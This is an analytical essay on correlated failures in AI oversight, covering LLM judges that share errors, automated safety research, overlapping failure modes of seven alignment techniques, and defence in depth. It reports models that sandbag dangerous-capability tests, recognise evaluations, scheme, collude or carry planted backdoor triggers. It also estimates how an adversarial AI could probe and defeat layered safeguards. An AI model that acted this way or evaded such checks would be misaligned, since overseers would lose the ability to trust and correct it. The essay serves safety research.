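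Every company may be weak on existential safety because the problem is hard. Nobody has shown how to control an AI system much more capable than people, so even an excellent company might deserve a low grade. The reviewers may also have set an unusually high standard. Several are known for their concern about existential risk, and some rejected the companies' main research approaches as inadequate. A different panel might well have given higher grades, but the same experiments and independent reviews would still have been missing.

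Competition is a third likely cause, and it can lead one company to weaken its safety commitments after another does. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for example, replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company.

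If a single company's system could cause a disaster, every company has to keep its systems safe, and Anthropic's higher grades don't protect against a failure at xAI. Correlation between failures can help when every company must succeed, but this correlation brings no benefit because one company's retreat triggers another's.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Index suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a lasting alternative. The reviewers want outside verification and a minimum standard for every company. If that standard did not depend on competitors' behaviour, one company's retreat would be less likely to spread to others. It would also help the lowest-ranked companies most, but all companies would still lack a method of control that nobody has yet found.

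## Language models that make the same mistakes

Checking an AI company's safety work takes a lot of skilled labour, and developers increasingly use AI for it. One language model grades another's answers, monitors its behaviour or reviews its research. Developers can use several models from different companies, so that one may catch what another misses. Whether a single objection is enough to stop a mistake or the models decide by majority vote, the protection depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

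### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

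Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

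Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict just because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Students who have never met also choose the same wrong answer when they forget the same step. But comparing two models' answers to find mistakes will miss any wrong answer they share, whatever the cause. On HELM, this method would miss the errors on about three in five of the questions that both models in an average pair get wrong.

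Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also tended to choose the same wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. On HELM, a pair's agreement was about two percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about five points higher when one of the models was more accurate by one standard deviation.

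This may be partly because models, as they improve, lose the mistakes that only one of them makes and keep those that come from hard or misleading questions. Similarly, testing the German reactor-protection programs removed most individual faults but left most of those that came from the specification.

A benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A lawyer who could check each proposed answer against the statute would therefore benefit from having 15 models, but a majority vote selects the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

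### Judges that share the mistakes they grade

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages the totals over all questions to get the observed agreement. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² ÷ 3, or 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A score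 of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark written answers from 39 models to thousands of questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

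A judge without an answer key has to grade against the answer it would have given, so it accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes and rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong. This can raise the scores of similar models even if the judge does not identify them as similar. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only part of the bias.

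High agreement between judges can also be a good sign. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three AI judges decided whether a review had found an error that researchers had planted in a paper. The judges had a record of the planted errors, and their votes had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. A second panel, with one judge replaced by a different model, had no answer key when deciding whether other criticisms were valid, and its votes had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.58. Judges with an answer key agree mostly because they are right, but agreement without one is harder to interpret because it could come from shared knowledge or shared mistakes.

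### How many independent models a group is worth

The effective number is how many independent models would be as good as a correlated group. Suppose that n models each make an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) ÷ n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

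For m independent models, it would be σ² ÷ m. The two are equal when

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A group of n models is equivalent to n independent models if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and to a single model if ρ is 1. As the group grows, the effective number of independent models approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so a thousand models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

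Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this formula to AI agents that bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten copies of one small Llama model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In separate runs with four small models, errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, which gives almost the same result:

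10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.679) = 10 ÷ 7.111 ≈ 1.41.

The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. Varying the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference. Between different models, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten forecasters about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from a test about popular misconceptions, which may have made the correlations unusually high.

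Bigger models from different companies can also make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of them can provide far fewer independent votes than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge was right more often than the majority vote.

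That comparison slightly understates the panel's usefulness, because nobody can identify the best judge without the correct answers. The average judge was right only 67.5% of the time, so a vote is still useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is most accurate.

Kohli's panel also shows that correlation has opposite effects in the two basic arrangements. The expected numbers below come from multiplying the nine judges' individual success or error rates.

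| Out of 1,000 items | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges right | 29 | 290 |
| All nine judges wrong | 0.04 | 51 |

A task that needed all nine judges to be right would succeed ten times as often as it would if their errors were independent. But if the judges were backups, and one right answer was enough, they would fail about 1,300 times as often as independent judges would. Some of the 51 failures may be debatable, because the 100 people were divided on many items.

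Another weakness of the effective number is that it uses only correlations between pairs. These do not determine how often a whole group fails together, as the example of three safeguards that never all fail showed. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%). Statistical models that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would be wrong on between 2.1% and 2.3% of problems.

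Neither voting among these models nor choosing one of their answers could get more than 94.8% of the problems right. But 17 problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would cause every model that solved the problem to be marked wrong. A handful of such errors could account for much of the excess.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Forecasts are a useful test because the answers are usually not in the training data when a model makes a real prediction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on their estimates of the chances of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, so some had probably leaked into the training data. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The errors of each pair of models had correlations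 of 0.742, 0.748 and 0.822, and removing the questions whose answers had probably leaked made little difference. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the models are effectively a single oracle with some noise. That conclusion is too strong, because errors measured this way are correlated even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose two people know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen, and each makes random forecasts around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of the forecasts is 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

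0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

An unexpected outcome produces errors in both models' forecasts at once, so a correlation of 0.77 does not establish that the models share a bias. The human figures are comparable only if they come from the same measure. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that error.

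### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Some of the evidence for correlated errors becomes much weaker once researchers adjust for question difficulty. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), published in August on the small research site Future Shock, used answers from 395 models to 27,842 questions. The median CAPA score was 0.498, but the median correlation between pairs of models was practically zero (−0.018) after adjustment for difficulty.

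The adjustment uses a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, then uses these estimates to predict each model's chance of answering correctly. The remaining correlation measures whether two models fail together more often than predicted. The typical pair in Zinner's data does not, so shared difficulty can account for most of the raw agreement without any hidden flaw that particular models have in common.

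However, the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has learned the same myth, a question about it just looks hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) demonstrated this problem with data that Kim and colleagues had used. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and made some negative. But the correlations also seemed to vanish when the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common. They reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, because questions that had looked hard for every model turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's.

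Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming shared flaws. They could not tell whether the models on HELM shared flaws. On the more varied Hugging Face data, the models formed groups that matched developers and model families better than subject specialities, and they concluded that some of the correlation there was real.

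One way to avoid the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people, which explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Dividing the questions more finely raised that to 13.5%. But the questions people disagree on are not necessarily the ones that are hard for AI, so this measure may miss much of what makes questions difficult for the models.

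Zinner also tested ten AI systems on 1,500 new questions and, after adjusting for question difficulty, found a small positive correlation (0.068) between the errors of systems from different families. These systems probably share some error that difficulty doesn't explain, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

Even if difficulty explained everything, it would still matter to someone relying on the models. As with the independently written programs, models can fail independently on each question and still fail together far too often overall. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and each of three models gets 2% of those wrong. On the hard 10%, each gets half wrong. A single model then fails on 6.8% of questions overall. The chance that all three fail is

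0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.0125,

or 1.25%, about 40 times what multiplying 6.8% by itself three times gives. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote would be wrong 5.1% of the time, when independent models would make it wrong only 1.3% of the time. After adjusting for difficulty, a researcher would report a correlation of zero between these models. But a user usually doesn't know which questions are hard, so the adjustment doesn't make the group any safer.

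The best remedy depends on why the models make the same mistake. If only one family of models has learned a myth, a model from another family may catch it. If the question is hard for every model, replacing one with another will not help much, and the user needs a better model, more evidence or a way to check the answer directly.

Models can also fail together when they all receive the same bad input. In one of Zinner's stress tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Conflicts that severe may be rare in ordinary use, but if a company sends the same instructions to every checker, a flaw in those instructions can make them all fail together.

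### Why models err alike

One likely cause is overlapping training data, since the big companies all train on much of the public internet. If a mistake is common there, many models can learn it. Spiro found that even before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters had biases on different subjects that resembled the models' biases. This would be expected if the models learned their biases from human writing, but the comparison covers only five subjects.

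Similar training methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to give the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after this preference training. The correlation between the errors of copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. This is good evidence that preference training makes a single model's answers less varied, but it does not show that the training makes different companies' models more alike. That could happen if the companies reward similar answers.

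Models also learn directly from one another's output, a method called distillation. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) describes it as common for training small models. Distillation can pass on mistakes along with knowledge. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) looked at the roughly 2% to 4% of words that the teacher model got wrong but an ordinary student would have predicted correctly. Students that had learned from the teacher did 55% to 65% worse on these words, though they did 30% to 40% better on words that only the teacher predicted correctly.

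The oddest pair in the HELM data was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them, but distillation or some other undisclosed link might explain the match. Distillation is unlikely to explain all shared mistakes, though. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models only with models from other developers, partly to limit the influence of distillation, and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

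The causes of correlated errors are difficult to separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions and a reluctance to give top marks as possible reasons, but its data could not distinguish between them.

### Choosing a second model

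Someone choosing a model to check another has to weigh accuracy against diversity. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compare the two with the covariance formula, written in terms of the correlation. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

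Suppose two language models check the same claims, each accepts 20% of the false ones, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both will then accept about 9.8% of the false claims. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each checker's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Replacing one checker with another whose errors are less correlated but more frequent could therefore easily increase the share of false claims that both accept.

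Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights, using simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These are averages over many pairs, so diversity may help much more in a particular case. Still, a developer would do better to measure the error rate and correlation of each pair than to assume a different company's model is independent.

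Measuring the errors that models share normally requires correct answers, but contradictions can reveal some shared errors without them. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, it must be wrong about one of those claims. If two models both do this, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with written answers, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, so passing it is only weak evidence that the models' errors are independent.

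### When AI does the safety research

AI systems can already do some safety research very well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Claude agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), other Claude agents worked on reducing faults such as deception and flattery. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but, unlike the agents, could not refine their ideas through repeated testing. The second study used benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a method worked, so an agent's mistaken opinion of its own method could not affect the result.

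Other safety questions have no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider what happens when AI agents help decide whether the next AI system is safe to use. They worry that a large body of research could look convincing and still be wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Their example is ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming. Each paper is certain to be favourable if the system is safe, and has a 50% chance of being favourable if it is scheming. If the papers' errors are independent, ten favourable papers cut the chance of scheming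 to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes all ten papers favourable whether or not the system is scheming. Even if each paper's overall chance of being favourable about a scheming system is still 50%, the chance of scheming after ten favourable papers is about 2.4%, a hundred times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change that figure.

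Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, although human researchers share theories too. Many agents may be copies of one model, with the same training and blind spots. They can also produce far more papers than people can read, which makes hidden connections harder to find. And because developers train models to produce work that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. A reviewer might therefore catch a much smaller share of an agent's mistakes than of a colleague's.

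These reasons are plausible, but the paper does not measure how correlated the errors in AI safety research are. Some related evidence comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems reviewed 60 machine-learning papers from a leading conference. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Their written reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human reviews were, and they often asked the same stock questions about very different papers.

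Human scores better predicted which papers the conference accepted, but that is weak evidence that people judged the papers better, because the conference used those scores in its decisions. The similarity of the AI reviews is more worrying, since the main reason to ask for a second review is to learn what the first one missed.

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of agents helps to assess the next. Every assessment has to be right. If each one had a fixed chance of being right, correlation between them would make it more likely that they all are. But a wrong assessment can result in an unsafe system helping to assess the next generation, which lowers the chance that each later assessment is right.

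Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can combine correlated evidence correctly, using forecasting questions whose outcomes are known. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Fewer studies would make shared assumptions easier to find, but people would have to trust that the agents had not left out the most important evidence.

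## Seven alignment techniques and the failure modes they share

Developers have to train AI systems to behave well before those systems can help assess their successors. There are several alignment techniques for this, and many developers plan to combine them so that if one fails, another still works. In an October 2025 paper, Dung and Mai, a philosopher and a machine-learning researcher at German universities, examined whether seven of these techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions. A conference version came out in July 2026.

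Dung and Mai treat the techniques as backups for one another. They give a figure of one joint failure in ten billion cases for ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the techniques being independent. If just 1% of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, they fail together about once in 1,000 cases, ten million times as often.

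### How the techniques work

Most developers of language models already use learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that the second would rate highly. In learning from AI feedback, an AI system rates the answers by following a set of written principles called a constitution.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is a way to train systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. A person or a weaker model provides flawed examples, and developers hope that the stronger model will learn what the examples have in common and outperform its supervisor. In experiments, this has happened on some tasks but not on others.

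In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The technique relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Honest debaters can provably win even against much stronger opponents, but the proofs depend on idealised assumptions.

Iterated amplification also keeps a person in charge of tasks too hard for that person to do alone. The person breaks a task into easier parts and gives them to weak AI systems. Developers then train a stronger system on the combined result and repeat the process. The aim is that every ability the system gains comes from work a person supervised.

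In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. In one version, they train the model so that its internal activity breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful.

The last technique, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that would have no goals and take no actions. It would only explain observations and answer questions, and state how uncertain it was. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI systems that do act.

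Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, which can limit the harm from a system that training has failed to make safe. They expect these measures to be useful extra layers because such measures are so different from the seven techniques.

### Seven conditions for failure

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes are specific to one technique. Debate, for example, may fail if people are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths. Dung and Mai concentrate on seven failure modes that could affect many techniques at once.

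| Failure mode | Condition |
|---|---|
| High cost | Developers can't or won't pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance |
| Capability growth | AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps |
| Early deception | Systems begin to fake good behaviour early in their training |
| Collusion | AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead |
| Emergent misalignment | Training on one narrow bad task makes a system behave badly in general |
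| Hard evaluation | Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it |
| Dangerous generalisation | A system behaves well in training but not in new situations |

High cost differs from the other failure modes because the technique might work perfectly if developers used it. Dung and Mai give the example of building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010. This would be safe, but hardly any developer would agree to it.

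Emergent misalignment is a fairly recent discovery. Researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. This could happen by accident or on purpose.

### Where the techniques overlap

In the next table, "yes" means Dung and Mai think the technique has the failure mode. An asterisk marks an entry that their text contradicts.

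| Technique | High cost | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
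| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into the way companies train models today, but they share five failure modes. According to these entries, adding AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation to human feedback doesn't protect against any of its failure modes, because both share all of them and add collusion.

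The three techniques have much in common because they all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from huge amounts of text, and they all need somebody or something to judge its work. If the model learned to deceive before this adjustment, it can give the answers that training rewards under each technique. If its work is too advanced for people to judge, human ratings stop being useful. An AI judge may remain useful for longer, but nobody has shown that AI feedback works when the judge is much weaker than the model it rates.

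Dung and Mai cite some experimental evidence that standard techniques can fail together. In a 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not remove the misbehaviour, even in combination. The researchers had planted the trigger, so the study shows that joint failure is possible but not how common it is.

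Debate and representation engineering mostly fail in different ways. Debate could expose a deceptive system that representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering doesn't need a judge who understands the system's work, and it might suppress the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment. They share one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Debate can teach a system to be honest only in debates, and training a model against a detector of dishonest thoughts can teach it to hide them better.

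Dung and Mai conclude that the pair of representation engineering and debate "prevents almost all failure modes" and deserves much more research. That is true if early deception and a jump in capabilities don't occur together. If they do, early deception can defeat representation engineering while the jump in capabilities defeats debate, so neither technique works.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of the seven conditions independently has a 20% chance of occurring, and that a technique fails only when at least one of its own failure modes occurs, and always fails then. Counting each "unclear" as a "no" gives the following results.

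| Techniques in use | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | 67% |
| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong | 67% |
| Representation engineering | 36% |
| Representation engineering and debate | 29% |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 7% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs, so only the comparisons are useful. Adding debate to representation engineering helps little. The pair still fails 29% of the time, with 20 percentage points coming from dangerous generalisation and the other nine from early deception happening together with something that defeats debate. If early deception occurred in exactly the cases where capabilities jumped, debate would add nothing and the pair would fail 36% of the time. Early deception and capability jumps could well occur together, since a more capable system is probably better at deceiving people.

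Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair in the table that shares no failure mode, even if each "unclear" counts as a "yes". They might also work together in practice, with a Scientist AI guarding an ordinary system that developers have adjusted by representation engineering. The obstacle is cost. If there is an 80% chance that nobody pays for Scientist AI, the pair's failure rate in the simple model rises from 7% to 29%, no better than with debate.

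Dung and Mai therefore want governments to make developers more willing to pay for safety. They suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue Scientist AI, because private companies that did so would risk falling behind. They find iterated amplification less practical, since a person has to break up every task.

Even with enough money, nobody could just combine all seven techniques. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit current training methods. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new design. The three techniques that share the most failure modes are therefore among the four that are easiest to combine.

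Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that made resistance less likely. This helps only if developers notice the problem in time, which they probably won't if the problem is deception.

### Judgements, not measurements

All the entries are judgements based on theory and a few experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. The analysis is still useful, because asking why each technique might fail is a reasonable start when nobody has data. But the table format makes the entries look more comparable than they are.

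Some of the "yes" entries are much less well supported than others. Dung and Mai mark human feedback as vulnerable to emergent misalignment because researchers have produced it in models trained that way. For AI feedback, they only infer the vulnerability from the similarity of the two methods. They also mark weak-to-strong generalisation as vulnerable to deception, though they write that good enough feedback might prevent it.

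The "yes" entries also don't measure how strongly two techniques' failures are correlated. Suppose a condition occurs 10% of the time, and two techniques each fail 1% of the time without it. If each fails 20% of the time when the condition occurs, they fail together in about 0.4% of all cases. If each instead fails 90% of the time when it occurs, they fail together in about 8% of all cases, or about twenty times as often. Either pair would get the same two "yes" entries. These figures assume that the two techniques fail independently once the condition has occurred.

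Dung and Mai's text and table disagree in several places. The table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to early deception or collusion, but they write that the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They write that capability growth is a failure mode of Scientist AI, because even a system without goals might manipulate people or help criminals, but the table lists this as unclear. Their discussion describes representation engineering as moderately expensive and not vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, while the table lists it as cheap and vulnerable to that failure mode.

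The July 2026 version repeats all of these inconsistencies. The first matters most, because correcting it gives iterated amplification four failure modes instead of two. Dung and Mai recommend iterated amplification and Scientist AI for having the fewest failure modes, but representation engineering has only two, even in the uncorrected table. If Scientist AI is vulnerable to capability growth, the failure rate for combining it with representation engineering rises from 7% to 13% in the simple model, which is still the lowest of the combinations above.

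Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails along with the others. Whether this is good advice depends on the failure rates. Suppose a company's present technique fails 10% of the time. If the company adds an independent technique that also fails 10% of the time, both will fail in 1% of cases. If it instead adds one that fails only 2% of the time, but always when the first does, both will fail in 2% of cases, so the less reliable technique is the better addition. But a technique that fails 0.5% of the time is better than either, however correlated its failures are. Techniques that seem different may also still fail together. In the experiments with pairs of language models, choosing models from different families often did little to reduce the errors they shared.

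Researchers can sometimes replace such judgements with measurements. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, but almost all of the correlation disappeared once they accounted for how hard each attack was to block. This is reassuring only if attacks arrive at random, but attackers can choose the ones that are hard to block.

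### What companies and governments mean by defence in depth

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* summarises defence in depth: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." Nuclear regulators would want more than redundancy, since they expect it to protect against random failures but not against common causes. After incidents with a new model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth. The new system monitors whole sequences of actions, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable.

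The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines defence in depth as layers of "independent safeguards". It compares this approach to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infectious disease. The comparison also shows how hard independence is to achieve, since people who refuse a vaccine may be less willing to wear a mask.

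A typical AI product combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests with filters on its inputs and outputs, and perhaps a monitor. If the filters are also language models, they may make the same mistakes as the model they guard. Bengio and colleagues also count controls outside the AI system, such as checks on who buys the materials for a biological weapon. These controls are much more likely to fail independently of the model. A supplier who refuses to sell a dangerous substance provides protection even if the model has deceived its developers or generalised badly from its training.

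A layer also has to be running to provide protection. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 these did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. This was a gap in one layer, not a correlated failure, but multiplying the filters' failure rate by that of the model's own training would still have overestimated the protection.

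### An adversary that makes safeguards fail together

Some critics think correlations between failure modes hardly matter, because a sufficiently intelligent AI system could make unrelated safeguards fail at the same moment. Engineers can assume that the timing of a flood does not depend on whether a generator is out for repair, but a hostile AI system could wait until a safeguard was down, or disable it.

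The usual reply is that the system may have no information about some safeguards. It can't prepare for those, and finding them by trial and error could set off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit the system's computing power or access, which makes it worse at defeating the others.

Both sides have a point, and which is right depends on how much the system knows and how often it can try. Suppose it has a 95% chance of getting past a safeguard it knows about and a 10% chance of getting past one it doesn't. It would get past five known safeguards 77% of the time. If it doesn't know about two of the five, this falls to 0.9%. But if it can try 100 times without anyone noticing, it has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once, even if it learns nothing from its failures.

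Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Companies and researchers publish much about their safety methods, and models are trained on public text. An AI system that helps write or test the safeguards would have even more information about them. A company could keep some details from its models, but also hiding them from outside reviewers would make it harder to discover that two safeguards share a weakness.

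The objection therefore weakens the case for multiplying failure rates, but Dung and Mai's analysis is still useful. Two of their seven failure modes, deception and collusion, already involve AI systems working against their developers. An adversary also needs each safeguard to have a weakness it can reach, so it helps to know which safeguards share a weakness that a single trick could exploit. Accidents can also happen without an adversary, because a model that has learned the wrong lesson from its training can get past several safeguards without trying to.

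### Models that recognise tests

Most evidence that an alignment technique has worked comes from how the model behaves in tests. Benchmarks, simulated attacks by experts and outside evaluations are not fully independent checks, because they all depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in real use. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could pass all of them.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models recognise tests, notes that such tests provide the main evidence in companies' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

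Models can recognise many tests. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that some models have done worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls the problem "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

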